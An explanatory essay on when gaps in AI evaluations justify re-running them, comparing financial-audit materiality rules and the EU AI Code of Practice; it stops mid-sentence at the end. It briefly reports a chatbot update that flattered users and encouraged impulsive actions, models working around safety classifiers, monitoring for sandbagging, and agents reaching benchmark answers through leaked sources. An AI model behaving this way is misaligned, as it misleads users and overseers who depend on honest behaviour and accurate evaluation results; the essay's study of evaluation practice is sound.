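# When a gap in an AI evaluation justifies running the evaluation again

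## What an evaluation concludes and what counts as a gap

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI system and a method for grading its answers. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a system is ready for release, buyers run them to choose between products, and government institutes run them to look for dangerous abilities. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, reports that people increasingly rely on such tests for assurances of safety and that there are serious doubts among researchers about how people use them.

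Evaluations often turn out to have gaps. Someone may notice, months after the results are out, that the testers never tried a certain kind of request or that the answer key was wrong. Running everything again takes money and time, but keeping the original result may mean relying on a false one. The field has no settled rule for choosing between the two. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, said that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, advises evaluators who find a problem to document it and assess whether it warrants re-running the affected portions. It leaves that assessment to the evaluator's judgement.

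### From test items to a decision

A test item is a single question or problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks (published evaluations that many teams reuse) and describes how items lead to a claim. Researchers start from an ability they care about, then choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task. In the benchmark GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key exactly. The items are always a sample from a much larger set of problems the researchers could have used.

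The score then supports a conclusion, which informs a decision. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, specialist teams test a new model and write a report on its capabilities, and a separate internal team criticises the report. The chief executive and one other executive then decide what level of protection the model needs, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

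In a smaller, invented example, a company has built a customer-service assistant and may release it if it fails on fewer than 2% of requests. Its testers put together 2,000 prompts that resemble what customers ask. This is a representative test set, unlike an adversarial one, which testers build by searching for inputs that make a system fail. The assistant fails on 16 of the prompts (0.8%), and the testers calculate an upper limit of about 1.2% for the failure rate. They conclude that the rate in real use is below 2%, and the company decides to release the assistant.

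Each step in that chain needs its own support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together suffice for the step from the score to the rate in real use. The test data must be independent of the model, so that developers have not trained it on the answers. The items must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. The step to a decision has other conditions, including that the decision rule reflects what people value and is fair across subgroups. A single failed condition can invalidate the inference. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that two well-supported steps may still not support a combined inference, because the system or the population can change between one study and the next.

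### What the upper limit means

The count of 16 failures is partly luck. With a different 2,000 prompts from the same stream of requests, the testers might have counted 11 failures, or 22. The one-sided 95% upper limit allows for this by giving roughly the highest true failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result. If the assistant really failed on 1.2% of requests, the testers would expect 24 failures in 2,000 prompts and would see 16 or fewer only about one time in twenty. A team that used the method on many evaluations would find its upper limit above the true rate about 95 times in 100. Concluding that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 1.2% requires further assumptions, though people often read the limit that way.

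The figure comes from the Wilson score method, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning in ordinary language, uses for its error bars. Write *p* for the measured failure rate, *n* for the number of prompts and *z* for 1.645, the value that leaves 5% of a bell curve above it. Then:

upper limit = [ p + z²/2n + z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

With *p* = 0.008 and *n* = 2,000, this gives 0.012, or 1.2%. A simpler textbook formula adds a multiple of the standard error to the measured rate, but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a system has no failures in 50 prompts, the simpler formula gives an upper limit of zero, while the Wilson method gives about 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on small evaluations, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason.

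The margin is the distance between the measured result, including its uncertainty, and the point at which the conclusion would change. Here it runs from 1.2% to the 2% limit. Readers of published benchmarks often can't work out the margin. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The limit accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled. It assumes that the prompts came from the same distribution as real requests and that the grader marked them correctly. If either assumption is false, the true rate can be well above 1.2%, and a larger sample with the same fault would only make the wrong figure look more precise.

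### Four kinds of conclusion

Whether a gap matters depends on what people concluded from the evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a public account of the tests before release, has examples of all the main kinds of conclusion:

- An absolute score. Certain rare behaviours, such as working around safety classifiers, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.
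- A ranking. The models set a new state of the art on several outside benchmarks.
- A pass against a limit. Mythos 5.1 falls short of the company's "CB-2" threshold, the point at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons.
- "Not found". Monitoring turned up no instances of sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance.

If the grader in the customer-service case overlooked five failures, the true count is 21, or 1.05%, and the published score of 0.8% is wrong. But the upper limit rises only to about 1.5%, so the assistant still meets the 2% limit. Its ranking against a rival assistant also stands if the grader missed failures at the same rate for both, but may flip otherwise. If the team also reported finding no leaks of customer data, and one of the five overlooked failures was a leak, that claim is false regardless of the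 margin on the failure rate.

The same unevenness appears in real cases, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image classifiers for years. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when another team rebuilt its test set by the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was a problem for anyone who had relied on the scores as a measure of general accuracy, but not for anyone who had used them to pick the best model.

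But a ranking can fail when an evaluation holds back one model far more than another. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Its maintainers ran every model in the same scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%, behind the older Opus 4.1 at 51%. According to the maintainers' post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Opus 4.5 scored 78% in another scaffold, Claude Code, and took first place. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold. The shared scaffold had therefore held back Opus 4.5 far more than Opus 4.1.

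What a score or ranking describes can also be ambiguous. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because the second includes the added uncertainty from sampling the questions. A gap in the sampling doesn't weaken a claim about the benchmark's exact questions, but few people who make decisions care about those.

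"Not found" is the most fragile of the four conclusions because its strength depends on how hard the testers looked. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### Three kinds of gap

A gap is anything that an evaluation's conclusion depends on but that the evaluation did not test or score properly. For example, if a team tests an assistant only in English, the evaluation has no gap when the team claims only that the assistant works in English, but it does have one when the team makes a claim about all customers, including those who use other languages.

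The most familiar kind of gap is an omitted failure mode, a distinct way of going wrong that no test covered. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Tests before the launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no score reflected this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update within days of the release.

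Another kind of gap is a defective test item or grader. After the change of scaffold on CORE-Bench, the maintainers found that their automatic grader had also marked correct answers wrong, in some tasks because of tiny rounding differences. One task was impossible because a required dataset was no longer online. Correcting eight grades and dropping the impossible task raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a manually checked score only for that entry, so the 95% is not comparable with the automatically graded scores below it.

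The last kind of gap is too little elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models increasingly large budgets of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on a suite of cybersecurity tasks. The models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. A tester who stopped at a smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

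These gaps distort results in different directions. A bad grader can push a score up or down. Too little effort normally makes a model look less capable than it is, which is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound that someone with better tools or more computing power may exceed. An underestimate still supports the conclusion that the model can do at least this much, but it makes it dangerous to conclude that the model cannot do something. If an evaluation omits a failure mode, there may be no evidence about the direction or size of the error, because there are no answers to examine.

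A gap is material if it could change the evaluation's conclusion or a decision based on that conclusion. Much of the disagreement over re-running evaluations is about how to tell whether a gap is material and who should have to show that it is.

### What a team can do about a gap

The possible responses differ a good deal in cost, and a team can combine them.

| Response | What the team does | What it requires |
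|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and disclose | Publishes the gap and leaves the result as it stands | A reason to think the gap harmless |
| Re-score | Grades the stored answers again with corrected keys or graders | Stored answers |
| Probe | Runs a small test aimed only at the gap, to learn whether to repeat the whole evaluation | A few new test items |
| Full re-run | Closes the gap and runs the whole evaluation again | Time, money and access to the same system |
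| Narrow the claim | Rewrites the conclusion to cover only what the tests support | A narrower claim that is still useful |
| Withdraw the result | Tells users to stop relying on it | Willingness to have no result for a while |

Which of these are possible depends on the kind of gap. Re-scoring can correct a faulty grader's errors if the team kept the full record of inputs and outputs, as NAAIMES recommends. It cannot show how the model would have answered questions it was never asked, or what it would have done with ten times the budget.

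Two corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts, show how the choice between re-scoring and re-running affects the score. In the single-agent test, an improved detector flagged three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic marked them wrong without re-running the problems, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent test, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and re-ran those problems, and the agents still got eight of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a drop of 0.24 points. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by nearly 0.9 points. Re-scoring takes less work, but it assumes that a model that took a shortcut could not have answered correctly without it, which was false for most of the problems that Anthropic re-ran.

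Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the claim for ImageNet by keeping the conclusion about which models are better and giving up the one about how accurate they are in general. Anthropic came close to withdrawing a result in its September 2026 tests, when a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The test appeared to have reached its ceiling, and it used simulated people as targets. Anthropic published the result but classified it as inconclusive.

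### The missing language

After testing the customer-service assistant, the team learns that none of the 2,000 test prompts was in a second language, although such requests make up 3% of real use. A random sample of 2,000 real requests would have contained about 60 of them, so the testers drew their prompts from the wrong pool rather than missing these requests by chance.

The upper limit of 1.2% therefore applies only to the other 97% of requests. For the remaining 3%, the team has no measurement and no stored answers to grade again. It could disclose the omission and keep the result, or restate the conclusion so that it covers only the main language. It could also test the assistant on a batch of second-language prompts, or build a new set of 2,000 prompts and run the whole evaluation again. To choose, the team needs to know whether failures in 3% of the traffic could raise the overall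 failure rate above 2%, and whether the company would want to release an assistant that passed overall but failed most of the customers who wrote to it in a second language.

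## The view that only a gap able to change the conclusion justifies a re-run

On one view, the team only needs to find out whether the missing second-language prompts could change the conclusion. If they couldn't, the team should disclose the omission and leave the result as it is. Otherwise, it owes more work to the people who rely on the result.

The argument for this view is that every evaluation has gaps, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a language model might go wrong. If every gap called for a full re-run, someone would soon find a gap in the re-run, and no result would ever be final. The extra work would also fall unfairly on the most careful testers, who find more gaps because they look for them in their own evaluations, and who might reasonably stop looking if each one meant a re-run.

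Re-running an evaluation over trivial gaps can also bias the result. The number of failures depends partly on luck, so each re-run gives the team another chance at a number it prefers. If the team also chooses which trivial gaps to act on, it can keep re-running the evaluation until it gets such a number.

Suppose the team had instead left out questions about gift wrapping, which make up 0.1% of requests. Even if the assistant failed on all of them, the upper limit would rise only from 1.2% to about 1.3%. The conclusion would stand, so by this test the team would not need to re-run the evaluation. Second-language requests make up 3%, and if the assistant failed on all of those, they alone would break the 2% limit, so leaving them out does justify a re-run.

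### Skipped procedures in financial audits

Financial auditors have worked under a rule of this kind since 1983. An auditor examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly, which investors and lenders rely on. Sometimes the auditor discovers after signing that the audit left out a necessary check. In the United States, *AS 2901* governs what the auditor does next. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies.

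The rule covers only cases in which the auditor skipped a necessary procedure but nothing indicates that the accounts are wrong. A separate standard, AS 2905, applies once the auditor learns of facts that existed at the date of the report and might have affected it. Evaluators face both situations. The missing second-language prompts fall under the first standard because nobody has yet seen the assistant fail in that language. OpenAI's case fits AS 2905 because ChatGPT users had already encountered the sycophancy that its tests had not tracked, which showed that the omission mattered.

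An auditor has no duty under AS 2901 to review finished work for omissions. Omissions tend to be found through a firm's internal inspections or a peer review. Once one is found, the auditor works through several questions.

The first is whether the procedure was necessary, judged by the circumstances at the time of the audit. For an evaluator, the question is whether the team should have run the test, given what it knew and what it meant to claim. The customer-service team should have tested requests in a second language, because it made a claim about all requests and some of them come in that language. If someone invents a new way around a model's safeguards a year later, the testers omitted nothing by this standard, although their conclusion may now be false.

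This step transfers badly to AI evaluation. Auditing standards specify many required procedures, such as confirming a company's cash with the third parties that hold it. AI evaluation has few such requirements, so a team has a lot of freedom to decide that whatever it skipped was optional.

The auditor then assesses how important the procedure is to their present ability to support the opinion on the accounts as a whole. The PCAOB suggests rereading the working papers, talking to the staff who did the audit and looking again at its overall scope. Because the test is about present ability, the auditor can count evidence that arrived after the report. An evaluator would reopen the stored outputs and ask whether everything now known still supports a failure rate below 2%. The phrase "as a whole" is harder to apply to evaluations. An audit of accounts leads to one main opinion, but an evaluation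 report often contains a score, a ranking and several claims that something was not found, and each needs its own check.

Other work may make up for the omission. In an audit, a different procedure may have tested the same thing, and a later year's audit may support the earlier opinion. For the assistant, the company might have complaint records from second-language customers in a pilot, or results for the same model in that language from another product. But a later evaluation is weaker evidence than a later audit. Next year's accounts start from this year's closing balances, so an old error tends to show up in them, but a new version of a model may behave well only because the developer fixed the old version's problem.

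Finally, the auditor considers whether anyone is relying on the report or is likely to. If so, and if the omission impairs the support for the opinion, the auditor should promptly apply the omitted procedure or an alternative that gives a satisfactory basis for the opinion. People can keep relying on an AI evaluation after the model is retired, because its score may still be used as a baseline in other comparisons.

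The auditor carries out the missing procedure rather than repeating the whole audit. The nearest equivalent for the assistant is a probe of a few hundred second-language prompts, with answers marked by someone who reads the language. If the new work turns up facts that would have affected the report, the auditor moves on to AS 2905. If no suitable procedure is possible, the auditor should consult a lawyer about their duties to the client, to regulators and to people relying on the report. Similarly, if the developer has withdrawn the version that the team tested, a probe is impossible and the team can only narrow or withdraw its claim.

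### When a small error is material

All of this depends on how much an omission has to matter, which accountants call materiality. The best-known US guidance on it is *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which sets out the views of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, and is not a binding rule.

The bulletin starts with a company whose errors, taken together, overstate its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor decide that this is immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%, a common rule-of-thumb threshold. The staff reject this reasoning. They accept a percentage as an initial step, but call it "only the beginning of an analysis" and list reasons why an error below 5% could matter.

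Auditors judge whether an error is material by its likely effect on the people who use the accounts. In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Under the accounting profession's own 1980 definition, an error is material if correcting it would probably have "changed or influenced" the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report.

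A developer who asks only whether the pass would become a fail applies a more lenient test than the accountants do, because a gap can influence a decision without reversing the result. A hotel chain choosing between the customer-service assistant and a rival might well choose differently on learning that nobody had tested the assistant in a second language, even if the overall failure rate does turn out to be under 2%.

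Most of the circumstances in which the SEC staff think a small error could be material have a fairly natural counterpart in AI evaluation.

| A small accounting error may be material if it... | A small evaluation error may be material if it... |
|---|---|
| turns a loss into a profit | turns a fail against a limit into a pass |
| masks a change in a trend | hides that a new version is worse than the last |
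| concerns a part of the business that plays a significant role | concerns a use or group of users that the developer advertises |
| affects compliance with regulations or loan terms | affects a legal duty or a promise to a customer |
| increases managers' pay | unlocks a launch bonus |
| conceals an unlawful transaction | conceals a leak of customer data |

The staff also want small errors considered separately and then in aggregate. Suppose the assistant's evaluation has three minor gaps, each of which could add at most 0.3 percentage points to the failure rate. Any one of them would leave the upper limit at about 1.5%, well within the 2% limit. All three together would take it to 2.1%, which a team would miss if it assessed each gap only on its own as it came in.

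An error still matters when another error offsets it. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and so reports the correct profit. The same can happen in an evaluation. A grader might miss ten failures on refund requests and wrongly mark ten good answers about delivery as failures. The overall failure rate would be right, but the rates for both categories would be wrong, which matters to anyone deciding where to let the assistant work alone.

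The staff are even stricter about deliberate errors. They believe investors would care about a practice of shading earnings up to just under a percentage threshold, whatever the sum. An AI developer who knowingly leaves a gap open because its likely effect falls just inside the margin is doing something similar.

The bulletin also supports the view's concern with cost, though in a passage about keeping accurate books, where materiality is not the test. Companies need not spend heavily to correct small misstatements, but failing to make a correction that involves little cost or delay is unlikely to be reasonable. This distinction usefully amends the view. A re-run may need a material gap to justify it, but re-scoring stored answers with a corrected key can take an afternoon, so a team has little excuse for leaving a known error in a published score just because the error doesn't change the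 conclusion.

None of this gives evaluators a numerical threshold. The board that sets US accounting standards considered general numerical thresholds in 1980 and rejected them because it thought no formula could capture everything in an experienced judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, is similarly cautious about a separate question, which systems should trigger an audit. It adopts a 12-month threshold but acknowledges problems with any single threshold and says future rules should keep it easy to change. Its example of a proxy that can go wrong is the amount of training behind a model, which early regulation used to decide which systems it covered.

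### Writing down what the conclusion depends on

Evaluators can judge much more easily whether a gap could change their conclusion if they listed the assumptions behind that conclusion before anyone found the gap. For the assistant, they would list that the prompts resemble real requests, that the grader marks answers correctly, and that the company will release the same system the team tested. The team can then check any gap against the list. Missing second-language prompts contradict the first assumption, but a typo in one prompt doesn't contradict any of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, took a similar approach in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, which names assumptions behind its conclusion.

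A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers who write safety cases use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would overturn part of the argument if it proved correct. Some defeaters, such as a week of logs showing that the assistant fails on 4% of requests, rebut the conclusion directly. Others, such as the missing language, undercut it, which means they break the link between the evidence and the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

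The two kinds correspond roughly to the two audit standards, with AS 2905 covering facts that contradict the report and AS 2901 covering missing support. Keeping the two kinds separate helps a team avoid treating a gap as harmless because nobody has seen a failure. If the team never tested the second language, it should expect to have seen no failures there, however bad the assistant is.

Writing the doubts down also makes it harder for a team to dismiss them later. If it has recorded that its conclusion depends on a representative sample, it can't easily claim that this never mattered once it finds the sample was unrepresentative. But a written list doesn't help with assumptions the team hasn't noticed.

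### The interested judge

The main trouble with this view is that the developer that ran the evaluation usually decides whether a gap could change the conclusion, and deciding that it could may delay a launch or embarrass the people who signed off. Companies face the same temptation to play down accounting errors. If managers judge a past error material, they must restate the accounts and warn investors in a public filing not to rely on the old ones, whereas they can correct an error they judge immaterial far less conspicuously or leave it alone.

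*The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) examines how managers argue that an error is immaterial. Its initial sample was 2,748 corrections of supposedly immaterial errors that US companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The SEC had asked for a written justification in 116 of these cases (4.2%), of which 108 could be studied.

The errors were often large. Managers reported the effect on earnings in 76 cases. In half of these, they reported misstating at least one period by 23.7% or more, and in three-quarters, at least one by 7.9% or more. The researchers also calculated the effect themselves for 154 quarters and years in a subset of the cases, and the error exceeded 5% of earnings in 78 of those periods.

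A trivial error can be a large percentage of profit when a company barely breaks even, and about half of the 78 periods were near break-even or had unusually low earnings. For 69 periods, managers argued that the benchmark (usually earnings) was abnormally low. Acito and colleagues checked each claim against the company's own record. In 12 of the 69 periods (17%), the benchmark was at least as high as its average over the previous three years, and the company was not near break-even. The count rose to 18 (26%) when they compared each period with the ones just before and after it. The SEC did not challenge any of the 69 claims.

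The study can't show how often companies in general dismiss errors that matter, because its sample included only errors that managers had called immaterial and the SEC had then queried. "Suspect" also doesn't mean false. The researchers found no sign that managers hid the worst periods, and mostly describe managers as forthcoming about large errors and sometimes aggressive in arguing that those errors didn't matter.

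Even so, two of the findings should worry anyone who wants AI developers to judge their own gaps. First, the SEC staff had introduced qualitative factors to catch small but important errors, but managers used them in these letters to excuse large ones. The 1999 bulletin doesn't address that use, and the SEC mostly accepted it. Second, about 40% of the justifications conceded that at least one of the bulletin's warning signs was present and still concluded that the error was immaterial.

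Across the wider database, corrections that companies booked in the current year exceeded 5% of that year's earnings in 12.6% of cases, compared with 25.9% when companies revised earlier years instead. Acito and colleagues infer that auditors are about twice as willing to accept a large error in accounts that are already published. A developer considering a gap in a published evaluation is also judging finished work.

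Defenders of the view can reply that the test itself is sound and that the remedy for a biased judge is an outside reviewer. Outside reviewers have a mixed record. The SEC, acting as one, challenged only about 16% of the justifications it received, and it explicitly disputed the size of the error in 6.4% of cases. The PCAOB's inspectors, who review the audits, found problems much more often. According to PCAOB (2024), in about 40% of the public-company audits they reviewed in 2022, the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. That was six percentage points more than in 2021 and 11 more than in 2020.

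The contrast suggests that reviewers who read only the company's explanation will tend to accept it, though the two kinds of review looked at different things, so their rates aren't comparable. A reviewer with the company's figures for other periods could easily test the doubtful claims about low earnings. A reviewer of an AI evaluation would need the prompts, the stored answers and the grader's instructions, because there is no other way to check a developer's statement that an untested language is "unlikely to affect overall results".

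### The replacement for AS 2901

Auditing's own rule will become stricter on 15 December 2026, when a new version of PCAOB's *AS 2901* replaces the one from 1983. The old version applies only when an auditor has omitted a necessary procedure, while the new one applies to any "engagement deficiency", meaning any failure to comply with the professional or legal requirements for the audit.

The new rule also reverses the presumption about reliance. It requires the auditor to act unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report, whereas the old rule requires action when the auditor believes somebody is relying on it or is likely to. The report's appearance in the company's most recent filing of the relevant kind is ordinarily evidence of reliance.

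The required response still depends on how serious the deficiency is. If the evidence doesn't support the opinion, the auditor must gather enough to support it or take steps to stop people relying on the report. For any other deficiency, the auditor must take action suited to its nature and severity, which may include preventing a repeat in future audits. Under QC 1000, the wider quality-control standard that the PCAOB adopted at the same time, a firm that finds a deficiency but decides the evidence is sufficient anyway must record its reasons.

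The auditor therefore has to respond whether or not the gap is material, and materiality affects only the choice of response. An AI developer following the new rule would need some response to every known gap in an evaluation that people still use. For the gift-wrapping questions, that could be a note in the file and a few extra prompts in the next test set. For the second language, the team would have to test in that language or tell people to stop relying on the 2% claim. The team could answer that a gap was immaterial only if it gave its reasons, which offers modest protection against bias when the people judging materiality have a stake in the result.

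The PCAOB delayed the new version of AS 2901 by a year but did not change its text (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026, the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* proposed loosening QC 1000 after audit firms complained about its cost and complexity. The changes the PCAOB adopted in September did not include AS 2901 (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved those changes in November, and the December effective date stayed the same (Prickett, 2026).

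The rollback did weaken two related safeguards. The largest audit firms no longer need an outsider to examine the judgements behind their annual review of their own quality control. A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to look for similar ones in other audits only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to an unsupported or inappropriate conclusion.

In the PCAOB's example of that second change, an audit team fails to confirm a company's cash with the third parties that hold it. The company has so little cash that the omission can't affect the audit opinion, but the firm must still ask whether its teams skipped the same step for another client, where cash matters a great deal. AI developers can face a similar problem because they reuse test sets and graders from one product to the next. A set of prompts in one language may be adequate for a product used in only one country, but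 leave a serious gap in the evaluation of the next product built on the same template.

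## The view that re-runs should follow rules fixed in advance

On this view, a team should write down what will make it test again before it sees any results, because the people who judge a gap may have a stake in the answer. When one of those things happens, the team tests again without first having to agree that the gap was material.

Before its first run, the customer-service team could have written a rule that if the test set was missing any kind of request that made up more than 1% of real use, the team would test that kind within two weeks and publish the result. Nobody would yet have known how well the assistant performed in a second language, so nobody would have had a motive to set the threshold at 4% instead, as many people would once the assistant had passed and the company had announced a launch date. The managers who defended large accounting errors as immaterial all knew the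 size of the errors when they made that argument.

Fixed rules can also catch gaps that nobody has noticed, whereas a materiality test can be applied only after someone has found a gap. Suppose the assistant fails on half of all second-language requests and on 0.8% of the rest, or about 2.3% overall, and nobody at the company suspects it. If the team's rule is to draw 2,000 fresh prompts from live traffic every six months, about 60 of them will be in the second language, and the team should expect about 46 failures in total instead of the original 16. The upper limit stays below 2% only with 29 failures or fewer, so the assistant would almost certainly fail the re-run, and the team would look for the reason.

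### Rules about defects and rules about dates

The view has two forms, which address different problems. Under a defect rule, the team repairs and re-runs the test whenever someone finds a fault in it. Under a schedule, the team re-runs the test at fixed intervals or after a defined change, such as a new version of the model.

A defect rule covers the missing language, the wrong answer key and the broken grader, if someone finds them. Read literally, though, it requires the same re-run for a typo in one prompt as for a missing language. A workable version has to specify in advance how much to redo for each kind of defect. Testers would re-score after a grading error, re-run only the affected items after a faulty item, and re-run everything if the team drew the whole set from the wrong pool. Even then, the rule discourages testers from looking for faults.

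A schedule avoids that problem because the re-run happens whether or not anyone finds a fault. But it catches a gap only if the team also updates the test. If the team had repeated its original 2,000 prompts every six months, it would have got a failure rate near 0.8% each time, and after five passes the result would have looked very reliable. A re-run triggered by a new model version has the same limitation. It can show that the new version does worse on the old prompts, but not how it handles requests those prompts left out.

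### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines both forms. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, available in full as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models and covers large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each such model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market.

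Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the developer to justify in detail, in its report, why the model's risks are acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A careful evaluator would keep a similar list of assumptions anyway, but under the Code a regulator also receives it. If the Code applied to the customer-service assistant, the company might have to write that its justification would no longer hold once more than 1% of customers use an untested language.

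Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds.

| Ground for an update | What has changed | A parallel for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed has come about | Whatever the developer listed | Second-language requests pass 1% of traffic |
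| The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools change materially | The model | The assistant gains the power to issue refunds |
| The model's use, or the systems that include it, change materially | The use | A bank adopts it for account queries |
| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | Experience in use | It sends one customer another customer's address |
| Tests lose external validity, test methods improve materially, or the assessment otherwise looks materially inaccurate | The evidence | Logs show that the prompts came from the wrong pool |

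Only the last ground is directly about the quality of the test. A test has external validity if its results can be used to infer how the model behaves outside the test. The Code suggests that developers demonstrate this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and how varied it is. A test conducted in one language has no external validity for a claim about customers who write in another.

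A broken grader fits the fifth ground slightly awkwardly. It damages what the Code calls internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate within the test itself, and the fifth ground doesn't mention this. A developer would have to treat the broken grader as a reason to think the assessment "materially inaccurate", which seems a fair reading, especially as the five grounds are only examples.

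The clause on better methods goes further than the 1983 auditing rule AS 2901, which judges an omission by the circumstances at the time of the audit. A developer that used the best tests available in March may still have to update its report if someone publishes a much better way to draw out a model's abilities in June. A result like AISI's finding about token budgets could require such an update from any developer that had tested with smaller budgets.

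The main trigger still requires judgement. The word "materially" appears five times in the five grounds, and the developer is the first to judge each one. The Code narrows that judgement, since a developer that wants to dismiss a gap may have to explain why the conditions it listed itself do not apply. But the Code has no explicit equivalent to the auditors' rule that a firm must record why it thought a deficiency harmless, only a general duty to keep track of key decisions in the risk assessment.

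The Code also requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The developer is excused if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for each risk. This last condition means, roughly, that the model scores no higher on quick benchmarks than a reference model that has already been assessed, and that the developer knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

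The first of these exceptions makes the fixed schedule less effective at catching faulty evaluations. If a model hasn't changed, six months can pass without any duty to re-evaluate it, even if the original evaluation was faulty. The evaluation is then repeated only if someone notices the fault and judges it material. The reference-model exception creates a different risk, because a gap in one model's evaluation can affect every model that relies on the comparison. The Code limits this risk by giving the developer six months after a reference model loses its status to either find another or complete the assessment it had skipped.

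Measure 4.1 requires developers to allow for some gaps before anyone finds them. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a developer must leave a safety margin for, among other things, too little elicitation, improvements in the model after the tests, and people getting around its safeguards. The Code gives no figure and requires only that the margin suit the risk. The customer-service team could do something similar by releasing the assistant only if its upper limit was below 1.5%. That margin would cover a few overlooked failures, but not a language in which the assistant fails half the time.

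### Updating a report without repeating the tests

A developer that has to update its report doesn't always have to run the tests again. Under Measure 1.2, the events that require an update also require a full risk assessment, in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses them with the help of model evaluations, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. But the developer doesn't have to duplicate any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", so a new report can contain old scores if the developer thinks they still hold.

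The rule about still-appropriate parts is sensible as far as it goes. After discovering the missing language, the customer-service company would have no reason to repeat its tests of how quickly the assistant replies. It might also want to keep its finding that the assistant never leaks customer data, but if it ran those tests in only one language too, that finding has the same gap as the failure rate. Under the rule, the developer has to notice this.

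Between full assessments, the Code requires lighter tests, which can be automated and need not meet its full standards of rigour. Developers choose the trigger points for these tests and must justify their choice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based largely on the Code, though METR doesn't present it as its recommendation. Its imaginary developer runs quick tests each time effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms) doubles, and after each later phase of training. It also tests before giving new teams access to the model or giving the model new tools.

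Poor results in these lighter tests can lead to a broader or full assessment. But nearly all the template's trigger points concern the model or its access, so a developer could go through all of them and still have a broken grader.

### What developers' own policies respond to

Developers also set rules for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The company must also do an extra analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The same applies if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any already analysed, and it then has 30 days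 to publish the analysis.

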